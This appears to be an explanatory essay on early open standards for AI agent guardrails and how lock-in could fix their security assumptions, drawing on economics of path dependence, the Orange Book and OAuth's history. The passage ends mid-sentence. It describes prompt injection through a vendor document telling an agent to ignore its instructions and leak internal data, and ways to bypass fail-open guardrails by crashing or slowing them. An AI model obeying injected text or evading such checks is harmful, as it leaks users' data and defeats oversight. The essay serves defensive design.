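# How early open standards for agent guardrails can lock in security assumptions

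## What is an agent guardrail interface, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that read files, run commands, query databases or send email. The software that runs the agent and executes its tool calls is the host. Hosts include coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, and programming frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI. Because a model can choose badly and outsiders can steer it, many deployments add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect an agent's inputs, tool calls or outputs and can block or alter them. A guardrail interface is the agreed format in which a host sends an event to a guardrail and receives a decision.

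Since late 2025, companies and volunteers have published several such interfaces as open specifications. Most of the text is field names, message formats and permitted answers. Some of these routine-looking details are security decisions, because they determine what information reaches the guardrail and what the host does when no answer comes back.

### One turn of an agent

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary. The host combines the request, the agent's standing instructions and the earlier conversation into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's response contains a tool call, a structured request to open the vendor's document. The host runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to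 the model, which may make another tool call. The loop continues until the model returns text without a tool call, and the host delivers that text to the user.

An interception point, which many products call a hook, is a defined moment in this loop when the host queries a guardrail. The guardrail returns a verdict, usually allow, deny or ask a person. Some interfaces also let it attach a warning or send back an altered version of the text.

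| Moment in the turn | What a guardrail can inspect there | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User input arrives | The request and any attached files | The request reaching the model |
| Prompt is complete | Everything about to go to the model | The model processing any of it |
| Model responds | The text and the planned tool calls | Every action in that response |
| Tool call is about to run | The tool's name and arguments | That one action |
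| Tool result comes back | The tool's output | The output reaching the model; the action is already over |
| Final output is ready | The answer | Delivery of the answer, but no earlier action |

The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, has these six moments plus startup and shutdown. *AARTS* (2026), a draft from the security company Gen Digital, lists twenty, including when an agent writes to long-term memory and when the host condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Individual products have more. *GENESIS* (2026), a paper on agents for mobile networks, counted 29 events in Claude Code in May, and the November version of Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33.

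The same reference traces a single check. Claude Code is about to run "rm -rf /tmp/build", a shell command that deletes a directory and all its contents without asking for confirmation. Claude Code first passes the tool's name and the command to a short script, which finds "rm -rf" in the command and returns a denial with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the command did not contain "rm -rf", the script would return nothing. That does not approve the call, which would still go through Claude Code's ordinary permission check.

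### The case for a common format

That script works with Claude Code, but another host may offer different events, include different data in them and require the answer in a different format. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026) describes how Gen Digital's staff ran into this problem when they built a security engine for several platforms. In one attack they wanted to stop, a model generates names for software packages that don't exist, and attackers register those names for packages containing malware that steals data. To catch this attack, a guardrail needs information on which package the agent is installing and where the name came from. One platform supplied all of that information, another supplied only the raw command, and a third emitted no event at all.

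A shared interface reduces the number of connectors that developers must write and maintain. If each of M hosts needs a separate connector for each of N guardrails, they need M × N connectors. With a shared format, each host and each guardrail implements the interface once, for a total of M + N implementations. For twelve hosts and ten guardrails, that is 22 implementations instead of 120 connectors. *ClawSentry* (2026), which presents a security monitor for agents, similarly argues that a gateway developers must rebuild for every framework "is not a gateway but a fork". The *Interceptors Charter* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol that connects agents to tools and data, also relies on this argument. MCP interceptors are a proposed standard way to attach checks to that traffic.

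Proxies placed between agents and tools do not by themselves remove the M × N burden. The programme of MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) described a landscape of custom-made proxies that merely shifts it to another layer. The saving also depends on the industry settling on one format, and there are already several. Two of them share the initials ACS: Microsoft's specification and a separate Agent Control Standard, covered in 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*.

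Making a guardrail portable can also limit the information it has to work with. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compares the places where a guardrail can sit. A guardrail inside the host's own process has access to the parsed tool call, the agent's identity and the framework's internal state, but every framework needs its own adapter. A guardrail on the network path to the model provider works with almost anything but has to reconstruct meaning from raw traffic. A guardrail on the tool protocol falls between these, because it receives every tool call and result as a structured message but has no access to reasoning that never becomes a tool call. ClawSentry makes a similar trade-off. Its adapters translate each framework's events into a common form and put whatever does not generalise into a separate field, which the central safety logic does not use.

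### Who may attack, and which parts to trust

Whether the missing information matters depends on the threat model, a description of who may attack, what they can do and which components are trusted. A security assumption is a condition that must be true for a design's protection to work.

The central threat to agents is prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions for the agent in material it reads. In the example from Palumbo and colleagues, the vendor's document contains a line telling the agent to disregard its instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The agent may comply, because the line reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that defences which mark some text as data and some as instructions impose a distinction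 that the underlying technology does not make. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its legitimate powers. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the warning that such attacks may never be totally mitigated. Scanning incoming text helps only in part. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that input guardrails often raise false alarms and also miss real attacks.

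Designers therefore tend to distrust the model and rely on other parts of the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's behaviour and relies on a trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. These include the operating system, the isolation around the agent, the policy, and the monitor that permits or rejects each action.

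Designs differ over which other components to trust. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents embedded in other applications, treats the host application as trusted and places a fully compromised host system out of scope. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents' actions, lists the agent framework and its workflow logic as untrusted, along with retrieved documents and the agent's own memory. It puts human approvers, whom an attacker could deceive or coerce, in a middle category. The software that runs the agent's loop can therefore be trusted under one design and untrusted under the other. A guardrail built to Agentao's assumptions can accept the host's reports without checking them, while one built to AARM's must intercept actions in a way that a misbehaving framework cannot bypass.

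### Why an interface cannot be neutral

No guardrail format is neutral between threat models, as a variation on the vendor example shows. Suppose the agent proposes to send the vendor an email that reads, "Our limit for the renewal is £40,000." In one run, the user typed that sentence and asked the agent to send it. In another, hidden text in the vendor's document told the agent to open the company's negotiating file and reply with the figure in it. The tool, recipient and words are the same in both runs, so a guardrail that receives only the message must give the same verdict. It therefore either lets the company's limit leak or blocks a legitimate request.

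*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states this in general form. Let H be the full history of a run and π(H) the part that reaches a given guardrail. The interface largely determines which part that is. If π(H) = π(H′) for a harmful history H and a harmless history H′, the guardrail cannot reliably decide whether the action should go ahead.

The information a guardrail receives limits how well it can perform, however good its detection method. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a guardrail that receives information I and may miss at most a given share of violations. Under that constraint, R(I) is the lowest rate of wrongly blocked harmless actions that any rule or combination of models can achieve using only I. If I can be derived from richer information I′, then R(I′) ≤ R(I), so extra information never worsens the best achievable rate, though it does not always improve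 it. The theorem covers a single decision and assumes that the guardrail's presence does not change what the agent proposes. This is a simplification, since a blocked agent often tries something else. Within that scope, whoever chooses an interface's fields limits how well any product that relies on those fields alone can perform.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the loss. They ran 45 risky workflows, each spread over several tools, against adapters that place checks where existing defences do. The adapters stopped 14 before the harmful effect took place. Cordon, their own system, holds back outward-facing actions until it can examine the whole task, and it stopped all 45. The adapters were stand-ins for real products, and the researchers designed Cordon for this kind of failure, so the gap is little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. But it suggests that checks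 in the usual places can miss most of them.

A guardrail can often keep its own record of earlier events. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent may send traffic to a production system only after it has recorded a review. A checker without memory accepts the routing step whether or not the review took place, because the step looks the same in both cases. A checker with memory can distinguish the two cases if the host reported every relevant step and labelled the steps as belonging to one session. Adding memory therefore makes the guardrail less dependent on what a single step shows, but more dependent on the host's reporting.

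The same holds for the remedy that Palumbo and colleagues propose, a policy that blocks an action if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. It would block the renewal email in the run where the agent opened the negotiating file and allow it in the other run. But the policy assumes that somebody has told the guardrail that the vendor's document is untrusted, that the file is sensitive and that both influenced the email. In Microsoft's specification, the host supplies these facts in a snapshot that accompanies every call, and the snapshot must contain all the session information the policy requires. If the snapshot is incomplete, the guardrail is in roughly the same position as the one that received only the message. Facts can also go missing between guardrails. *CONTINUITY* (2026) catalogues 32 classes of fault in systems that combine several controls,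 including cases where a fact that one control established is lost or weakened before the next one acts.

### When the check itself fails

Guardrails can crash, time out or return invalid output like any other software, so the host needs a rule for what to do when they fail. A fail-open rule lets the action through, and a fail-closed rule blocks it.

AARTS makes fail-open the default and requires hosts to offer fail-closed as an option. Křoustek defends the default for developer tools, where delay matters, and expects large organisations to revisit it. The specification warns that an attacker who can crash or overload the guardrail bypasses all protection in this mode. Because it also recommends a five-second timeout for tool calls, an input that takes six seconds to check may be enough. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* instead turns runtime errors into denials. In Claude Code, whoever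 configures certain kinds of hook chooses between the two behaviours through a setting with the values "continue" and "block".

A fail-open default assumes that attackers can't make the guardrail fail when it suits them, while a fail-closed default assumes that operators will tolerate stopped work during an outage rather than switch the guardrail off.

### Drafts with products already on them

Here, a specification is open if anyone may read it, implement it and propose changes. Microsoft publishes its text and code under the permissive MIT licence. AARTS takes proposals through a public repository, with its original authors as interim stewards, and leaves questions such as patent commitments for later. "Grassroots" means that people write these documents outside formal standards bodies, not that they are hobbyists. For example, the leads of the MCP interceptors group work at Bloomberg, Saxo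 Bank and the retailer Nordstrom.

Most of the texts are unfinished. AARTS is at version 0.1 and describes none of its contents as final. Microsoft labels its specification a public preview whose details may change before general release. The Model Context Protocol group lists its interceptor proposal as a draft. AARM is an exception, since the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published version 1.0 in February as a stable specification, but it sets requirements for a system and does not prescribe a message format.

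Companies are already building on these drafts. Microsoft has made its preview the policy layer of version 5.0 of its own Agent Governance Toolkit, and the security vendor Geordie already imports and exports policies in formats aligned with it. The team behind MCP Hangar, which runs a proxy that intercepts MCP traffic in production, decided in May to align the proxy with the interceptor proposal. The team's decision record, *ADR-005* (2026), notes that the original proposal had closed in April and that a revised text had replaced it, but in July WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) still described the original as open. The WorkOS article also reports that developers with working systems were bringing their production failures to the discussion of the draft. This is the best argument for building early, because use exposes mistakes while the text can still change.

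Every host that adopts a format, and every policy written for it, makes it harder to switch to a different one. At some point, this difficulty may keep a standard in place even though a better alternative exists, which is known as lock-in. The drafts already contain assumptions about who the attacker is, which component to trust and what to do when a check fails. If some of those assumptions turn out to be wrong, lock-in could make them difficult or impossible to change.

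## How can a standard make a security assumption hard to change?

A security assumption becomes hard to change when many products depend on it and no adopter gains by dropping it alone. In the 1980s, economists used typewriters, railways and cars as examples to explain how this can happen even if every adopter behaves sensibly. Critics replied that such cases are much rarer than the theory implies, and that an old standard can survive for decades for good reasons.

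### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, competing for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter weighs their own preference plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of that technology, then picks the one with the higher total and keeps it. With a guardrail interface, the bonus might come from the hosts, ready-made policies and experienced engineers that accumulate as the format spreads.

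Take an adopter who prefers B. Let a and b be the values of A and B to this adopter when nobody else uses them, s the bonus per earlier adopter, and n_A and n_B the numbers who have already chosen each. The adopter chooses A if

a + s·n_A > b + s·n_B, which is the same as n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s.

An online summary, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, describes this threshold as an absorbing barrier, because the market cannot come back once A's lead has crossed it. Suppose the adopter prefers B by 20 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 units to its value. The threshold is then a lead of 20/2 = 10 adopters. If A has 30 adopters and B has 20, the two are tied for this person, because A's adopters add 60 units while B's add 40, plus the 20 units of preference. Once A gains one more adopter, even people who prefer B choose A, and each of them increases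 A's lead.

Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game, so the winner depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. If A's supporters feel as strongly as B's, the two technologies are equally likely to win, and with these numbers the contest ends after roughly a hundred adoptions on average.

Reversing the outcome also gets more expensive with time. When A leads by 11, a subsidy of just over 2 units would persuade the next adopter who prefers B to choose it, but when A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to be more than 180 units. Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) concludes that small taxes and subsidies stop working once a market has locked in.

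The model simplifies by assuming that adopters can't wait, that nobody owns or promotes either technology, and that only past adoptions count. People choosing between standards also consider what others will choose later, so a belief that one standard will win can make it win, even if there is little evidence for that belief. But the bonus may level off, in which case two standards can share the market indefinitely. A company that runs a single host, for example, probably gains little from the thousandth adopter elsewhere.

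Arthur also describes a simpler route to lock-in that doesn't require a close contest between technologies, and he considers it the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to the technology. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Security standards are particularly exposed to this because attackers look for conditions in which an assumption no longer holds.

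### Why adopters may not move together

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in 1873 so that the typebars of an early typewriter would jam less often. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout survived more because of timing than efficiency. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The reference article *Path Dependence* gives David's three conditions for lock-in: parts that must work together, a technique that gains value as more people use it, and investments that are hard to reverse. Guardrail interfaces plausibly meet all three. Hosts and guardrails must exchange messages, each new implementation makes the format more useful, and a company that has written hundreds of policies for one format cannot recover that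 work.

Firms may keep an old standard even when they would all prefer a new one. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information do switch. The last firm to decide will follow the others, the firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first, which therefore switches. But when firms are unsure what the others want, each may be willing to follow but not to lead, because a firm that switches alone loses compatibility with the rest. Farrell and Saloner call the result "excess inertia", and communication between the firms can solve only part of the problem.

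An installed base, meaning the deployed products that already depend on a standard, makes it harder to be the first to switch. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) points out that the earliest switchers in a gradual transition bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility. The first host to adopt a new guardrail format would have few guardrails to choose from and might have to support the old format as well. The paper also identifies the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which newcomers adopt the new standard too readily and strand everyone who invested in the old one.

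Firms can sometimes avoid choosing between standards. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and the use of several standards at once among the ways to make products work together. For guardrails, though, converters help more with an incompatible format than with a mistaken assumption, because they can rename fields and rearrange a message but cannot supply information that the older host never collected. If the designers of the old format assumed that a guardrail doesn't need to know where a piece of text came from, the converted message still won't include the source.

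### When persistence is a problem

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists infer too much from the survival of an old choice. Some early choices are arbitrary but harmless, like parting one's hair on the left. Others turn out badly but were the best anyone could do with what they knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accept a claim of market failure only if people knew of a better alternative, had a feasible way to reach it, and still did not switch. They also count the cost of organising the switch, so if coordinating all users would cost more than the new standard would gain, keeping the old one is efficient.

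Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the keyboard story itself and consider the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard's superiority highly problematic. David had repeated a claim that typists could recover the cost of retraining on Dvorak within ten days. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan that also casts doubt on lock-in, because its laboratory markets never stayed with an inferior product. But the participants had no code to rewrite and no customers on old versions, so the result is weaker evidence about standards with a large installed base.

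Light-water nuclear reactors are a better candidate for lock-in than QWERTY. Cowan (1990) traces their dominance to the US Navy, which adopted the design for submarines and developed it heavily. By the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched, although Cowan reports that it is considered inferior to other technologies. The needs of the first large customer shaped a technology that later customers used for a different purpose.

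The objection still sets a useful standard of proof. An assumption can be old, widespread and regrettable without being locked in. To call it locked in, one needs evidence of three things:

1. The assumption fails in real deployments, and not only in a laboratory attack or a critic's argument.
2. A better alternative exists, adopters could use it, and its benefits exceed the cost of conversion.
3. Adopters stay because of the cost of coordination. They would move if enough others did.

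The last of these is usually the hardest to establish, because companies keep old designs for many reasons. Some don't know about the flaw. Some face a rewrite that would be just as expensive if everyone else had already switched. In security, someone else may also bear the losses. If a weak guardrail lets an agent leak a customer's records, the customer may suffer more than the company that chose it. A shared deadline would help companies that are waiting for one another, but it would do little for a company that has no reason to change. Good evidence of a coordination problem would be a product that already supports the better design but keeps the old one enabled because partners still need it.

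### Six places where an assumption can sit

Maintainers can replace one of a standard's assumptions without abandoning the standard, so the test has to apply to particular design choices. Six design choices matter most in a guardrail interface.

| Design choice | Example of an assumption it can contain |
|---|---|
| Who is trusted | The host reports events honestly and completely |
| What data passes | A tool's name and arguments are enough to judge an action |
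| When the check runs | Harm occurs only when a tool runs |
| Which verdicts can be expressed | Every action is simply acceptable or unacceptable |
| What happens by default or on failure | Attackers cannot make the guardrail crash when it suits them |
| What conformance demands | A product that passes the tests is safe in ordinary use |

Trust is often the least visible of these because it shows only in what a format leaves out. A format that trusts the host does not need signed records or a second source to check the host's reports against. If hosts turn out to be vulnerable, designers can add signatures, but then every host has to produce them and every guardrail has to verify them. During the transition, a guardrail that still accepts unsigned events from old hosts gains little protection, because a compromised host can pretend to be an old one.

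A standard can add an optional data field without breaking anything, and new hosts can start sending it immediately. But a guardrail cannot depend on the field until nearly all the hosts it serves fill it in, and policy authors have little reason to write rules that work on only a few hosts. A host may also lack the information the field requires. For example, recording which document influenced a tool's arguments requires tracking data through the whole agent, which is far more work than adding a field to a message.

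The timing of a check becomes part of each host's code. If operators later decide that a check must run before a tool call instead of after it, every host has to hold the call until the check finishes, which slows down applications built for speed. Adding a new interception point requires every host to pause at a new step in its loop, and some hosts may not have that step.

A new verdict is useless until hosts can carry it out. Suppose a format has only "allow" and "deny", and its maintainers add "ask a person". An older host that doesn't recognize the new verdict must either block the action, which stops legitimate work, or allow it, which removes the protection. Guardrail vendors can avoid both outcomes by using only the two original verdicts, but then host developers have no reason to support the third.

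A default is hard to change for everybody, even though any operator can alter the setting without asking anyone. Suppose a guardrail times out on 1% of calls. Under a fail-open default, those calls go through and nobody may notice. If maintainers switch the default to fail-closed, the same timeouts become failed tasks, and customers will blame the upgrade. The longer the old default has been in place, the more applications rely on it without their developers knowing.

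Conformance requirements, which set out what a product must do to claim that it meets the standard, give vendors a financial stake in the other five choices. Vendors spend money to pass the tests, and buyers require the resulting badge in their contracts. If a revision makes the tests stricter, an unchanged product can lose its badge, so its vendor has a reason to oppose the revision.

### What Internet engineers learned from deployed protocols

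*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008, RFC 5218) examined why some internet protocols spread and others did not. It found that the most important early factors were that a protocol met a real need and that people could adopt it one at a time. Good design and security mattered little at first, partly because attackers often ignore a protocol's weaknesses until enough people use it.

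RADIUS and TACACS+ are both protocols for controlling access to networks. TACACS+ supported encryption and was better designed in most respects. RADIUS offered no confidentiality, but its specification and source code were openly available early on, and it was more widely adopted. The same factors could favour a guardrail format with free code and a weak threat model over a more careful one that arrives a year later.

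People can put a successful protocol to uses its designers didn't have in mind. HTTP was designed to deliver web pages, but it became a general way for programs to communicate and to get through firewalls. Thaler and Aboba call such protocols "wildly successful" and warn that decisions suited to the original purpose can have undesirable effects in the new one. Something similar might happen with a guardrail interface if it were designed for a programmer's coding assistant and companies later used it for agents that make payments unsupervised.

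Whether a flawed protocol recovers depends largely on how easily it, or the standard around it, can be extended. WEP, an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, misused its cipher but spread anyway because it offered some security when there was no alternative. WEP itself was not extensible, but the surrounding Wi-Fi standard was, which allowed engineers to develop replacements. Some early online games could not be extended in this way, and they failed because players could cheat. By the test above, a flaw like WEP's is serious but need not be locked in if the surrounding standard can support a replacement.

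*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413; Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes a slower process, in which software fixes the rules rather than the written text. An old maxim of Internet design is that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Tolerance helps early products work together. But if existing programs accept a faulty message, the developer of the program that sends it never has to fix the fault, and new programs must accept it too. Eventually the fault becomes a de facto part of the standard. Strictness can also cause problems. The specification for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, allowed a connection's opening message to end with an empty extension field, but some widely deployed servers dropped any connection that began this way, so clients had to avoid sending such messages. This is a small example of ossification, the loss of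 the ability to change a protocol because deployed software rejects anything unfamiliar.

Deployed behaviour can also override a written rule about failure. The specification for BGP, which networks use to exchange routes, required a router to reset its whole session after receiving an invalid update. Many deployments responded more mildly, for example by treating only the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015, engineers revised the specification to document this practice and give precise rules for it. A guardrail specification that requires hosts to fail closed, blocking actions when the guardrail fails, could be overridden in the same way if hosts quietly let those actions through, but in this case the milder behaviour would remove the protection.

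Thomson and Schinazi observe two stable outcomes. If most existing products enforce the specification, a faulty new product fails immediately and its developers fix it. New products have to tolerate faults if most existing ones do. They conclude that developers of early implementations have a stronger duty to be strict, because quirks in those implementations affect everything that follows. Engineers questioned how widely this advice applies, and the board that published the document then approved it broadly but not unanimously. The advice only works where developers can update deployed software. Many agent products are updated often, so this condition may hold better for them than for routers, though companies' own policies may not change as quickly.

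### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense showed in the 1980s how conformance requirements can spread one customer's idea of security. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, appeared as a final draft in 1983 and in its definitive version in 1985. It sorted computer systems into four divisions, from D (minimal or no protection) up to A. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the Orange Book's assumptions to military users who shared large computers but held different security clearances.

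The dominant security model at the time, which David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed, rested on two rules. A program may not read information above its clearance, and once it has read secret information, it may not write to a less secret file. Together these rules keep secrets from leaking downwards, even if a hostile program is running on the machine. They do not stop a program with low clearance from writing to a more secret file, because that leaks nothing. A bank, by contrast, worries most about integrity, meaning that nobody alters an account without permission.

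Commercial buyers also lacked the military's system of clearances. MacKenzie and Pottinger judge that divisions A and B, which served that system, were "largely irrelevant" to these buyers, who wanted the simpler functions of division C. For a higher rating, the Orange Book required both more elaborate security functions and stronger evidence that they worked, so a vendor with a simple product and excellent evidence had no suitable rating to aim for. The two requirements were deliberately combined so that a programme manager could choose a system by its grade without understanding the details.

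High ratings took years to earn. The first system to receive the top rating was Honeywell's, and its original version sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on another system meant to earn that rating, then cancelled it, partly because its customers had largely moved from shared computers to workstations. Ratings could also depend on unusual conditions. In 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held a division C rating that applied only to machines with their floppy drives disabled and no network connection.

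The Orange Book passes the first two parts of the lock-in test fairly easily. Its idea of security did not suit many of the organisations that needed secure computers, and by the early 1990s European governments had an alternative that graded functions and evidence separately. The Orange Book fails the third part because buyers were not waiting for one another to switch. They bought cheaper, more modern systems with lower ratings, and the international Common Criteria later adopted most of the European approach. A decade of investment went into the military's assumptions, but buyers were not locked into them, because a bank's computer could work with other computers whatever its rating. A host and a guardrail that use different message formats need a converter to work together, so an assumption built into the format is likely to be harder to abandon.

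## What did OAuth assume, and how were its assumptions corrected?

OAuth is a protocol that gives one application limited access to a person's account at another without revealing the password. It resembles a guardrail interface more closely than the Orange Book does, because the two sides must exchange messages in an agreed format. Its first version also came from a small group working outside formal standards bodies. Several of its assumptions about attackers proved wrong, and engineers have been correcting them since 2009.

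### Access without a password

*The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) gives the example of Jane, who wants a printing site to print a holiday photo she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would have to give the printing site her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The printing site has to store the password, typically in readable form, and can reach everything in her account. Jane can revoke the site's access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. A break-in at any of these applications exposes the whole account.

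OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string of characters that represents a limited permission, such as reading one album for an hour. The application that wants access is the client. An authorization server checks who Jane is and issues the token, and a resource server holds the photos and accepts the token. One company often runs both servers. In OAuth 2.0, the authorization code flow works like this:

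1. The printing site sends Jane's browser to the authorization server. The web address includes the printing site's identifier, the access it wants, the address to return to and usually a random value named "state".
2. The authorization server asks Jane to sign in and approve the request.
3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the printing site with an authorization code and the same state value.
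4. The printing site checks the state value, contacts the authorization server directly, proves its own identity and hands over the code.
5. The authorization server checks that it issued this code to this client and that the return address matches. It then replies with an access token.
6. The printing site presents the token to the resource server, which returns the photo.

The code keeps the token out of Jane's browser, where other software might read it. A leaked code is less dangerous than a leaked token because it works only once and should expire within ten minutes. The state value links the response to the browser that made the request. Without that link, an attacker could insert a code for the attacker's own account into Jane's session, and she might then save her bank details to that account. Hardt's text requires clients to prevent this attack but only recommends using the state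 value to do it, so a developer who didn't know what the value was for could easily leave it out.

### The 2009 flaw

A small community of web developers agreed on OAuth 1.0 in October 2007. In that version, a client obtained a request token, sent the user to approve it and then exchanged it for an access token. The design assumed that the same person would start and approve each request.

In April 2009, the OAuth community published an advisory, quoted in CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009), on an attack called session fixation. The attacker opens an account at the printing site and starts connecting it to the photo site. Before reaching the approval page, the attacker stops, saves the page's address, which contains the request token, and persuades Jane to open it. Jane sees the photo site's real approval page with a real request from the printing site,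 so she can't tell that anything is wrong. After she approves, the attacker uses the saved request token to complete the process and reaches her photos through the attacker's own account at the printing site.

Twitter switched OAuth off while the community worked on the problem. In an announcement quoted by Liquidmatrix Security Digest, it said that Yahoo and others had made similar decisions. The corrected version, Revision A, followed on 24 June, two months after the advisory. *Updating Ruby OAuth Consumers to 1.0a* lists the changes. A client now had to supply its return address when obtaining a request token. After the user approved access, the server sent the browser to that address with a new secret, the verifier, which the client needed to get an access token. Because the verifier goes to Jane's browser, the attacker can't complete the attack described above.

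Deployed software changed more slowly than the specification. LWN's *perl-net-oauth* (2009) shows that Fedora's maintainers were still moving a Perl library to the corrected version in October 2009. The following January, Hedlund (2010), in *Confused about OAuth 1.0 vs 1.0a and Twitter API docs*, asked why Twitter's documentation still sent developers to the old specification, and found no support for the verifier in the other code examples. In December 2016, the maintainers of the sign-in software SimpleSAMLphp published an advisory on the same attack against their OAuth module. The original repair was probably fast in large part because a few large services ran the servers, and each could protect all its users by switching OAuth off.

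### Signatures give way to bearer tokens

OAuth 1.0 clients signed their requests. Each token came with a secret. The client used that secret and its own secret to compute a signature over the request, a timestamp and a single-use number. The server repeated the calculation and compared the results. A thief who copied the token but not the secrets could not sign new requests.

Developers disliked the signatures because a small difference in how two programs encoded a web address made a valid request fail. David Recordon of Facebook said in 2010 that developers had found generating signatures too difficult. Laurie (2010), at Google, replied that the companies promoting OAuth were really at fault, because they had not supplied software libraries to do the tricky work.

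OAuth 2.0 dropped signatures from its core. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in October 2012 as RFC 6749, part of the IETF's numbered RFC series of internet standards. Its companion, RFC 6750 (2012), defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Clients and servers therefore have to keep tokens secret in storage and rely on TLS encryption to protect them in transit.

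Eran Hammer-Lahav (later Eran Hammer), who edited both versions, had argued against this for years. In *Basic signature support in the core specification* (2010), an email to Hardt, he objected that new readers would take bearer tokens for the normal choice, although developers often set up TLS incorrectly on the client side. He wrote that the working group was "doing fine on interop, but doing pretty badly on security". He raised another problem in *What's the use case for signing OAuth 2.0 requests?* (2010). A client that follows links to new servers has to decide whether to send its token to each of them, and a dishonest server could reuse any token it received. A signed request would give that server nothing to reuse.

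Hardt and Eric Sachs of Google wanted signatures in a separate specification. Sachs argued that signed requests had uses beyond OAuth and should not delay the core standard, and Hardt agreed in September 2010 that they were a generic security mechanism. Hammer replied that waiting would do little harm because a growing number of companies were already releasing products based on the drafts. But those products were already creating an installed base two years before the standard was finished.

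The blog post *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens* makes the best technical case against Hammer. It considers an attacker who sits between client and server after a developer has turned off TLS certificate checks. Even with OAuth 1.0 signatures, the attacker can read all the traffic, forge the server's replies, which are unsigned, and alter the body of any request that isn't a web form. Repeating old requests may also work, because large services rarely keep the hard-to-maintain record of used numbers that would expose a repeat. The post recommends short-lived tokens that name the server they are for, so that other servers will refuse them. This works well against TLS failures but less well when a token leaks through a log file, where a secret that never left the client would still have protected the account.

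Hammer wrote an IETF draft that would have brought signed requests back as an extension, but the IETF's page on him, under the name Hammer-Lahav, lists it as expired. In July 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, Hammer (2012) announced his resignation as editor and withdrew his name from the specification. He described "death by a thousand cuts" with no single cause. *OAuth 2.0 and the road to hell* (Sporny, 2012) quotes him predicting major security failures within a couple of years and calling OAuth 2.0 "another hated protocol you are stuck with".

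### What app developers got wrong

In *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers* (2014), Eric Chen and colleagues examined more than 600 popular mobile apps and found 149 that used OAuth. Developers had implemented it incorrectly in 89 of these (59.7%), leaving the apps vulnerable. The study counted faulty apps rather than actual thefts, but the rate is high for software with so many users.

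Chen and colleagues attributed many of the errors to steps that the specifications left confusing or undefined for mobile developers. OAuth's designers had built it for websites that needed access to data. App developers also used it to sign people in, often by treating possession of a token as proof of identity. If Jane gives a malicious game access to her profile, the game's operator can send her token to another app. That app looks up the token with the profile service, finds that it is Jane's, and signs the operator in as Jane.

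Hardt had described this attack in 2012, in RFC 6749. The standard gives some clients no way to check which application a token was issued to, and it prohibits sign-in services from using the riskiest flow unless they add that check. The warning is on page 61, in the last part of the security considerations, and many developers presumably never read it.

### One known server

OAuth 2.0 left parts of the connection process undefined. Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook* quotes a passage from the specification acknowledging that developers may have to configure clients "manually and specifically" for one server. *OAuth is not a protocol* (2012) criticized OAuth because client code was, in practice, specific to a single service. Developers who build a client for one server have little reason to make it check which authorization server sent a response.

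That stopped being safe when sites began to offer several sign-in providers. Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz described the resulting "mix-up" attack in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016). Suppose a travel site accepts sign-ins from an honest provider and from one that an attacker runs:

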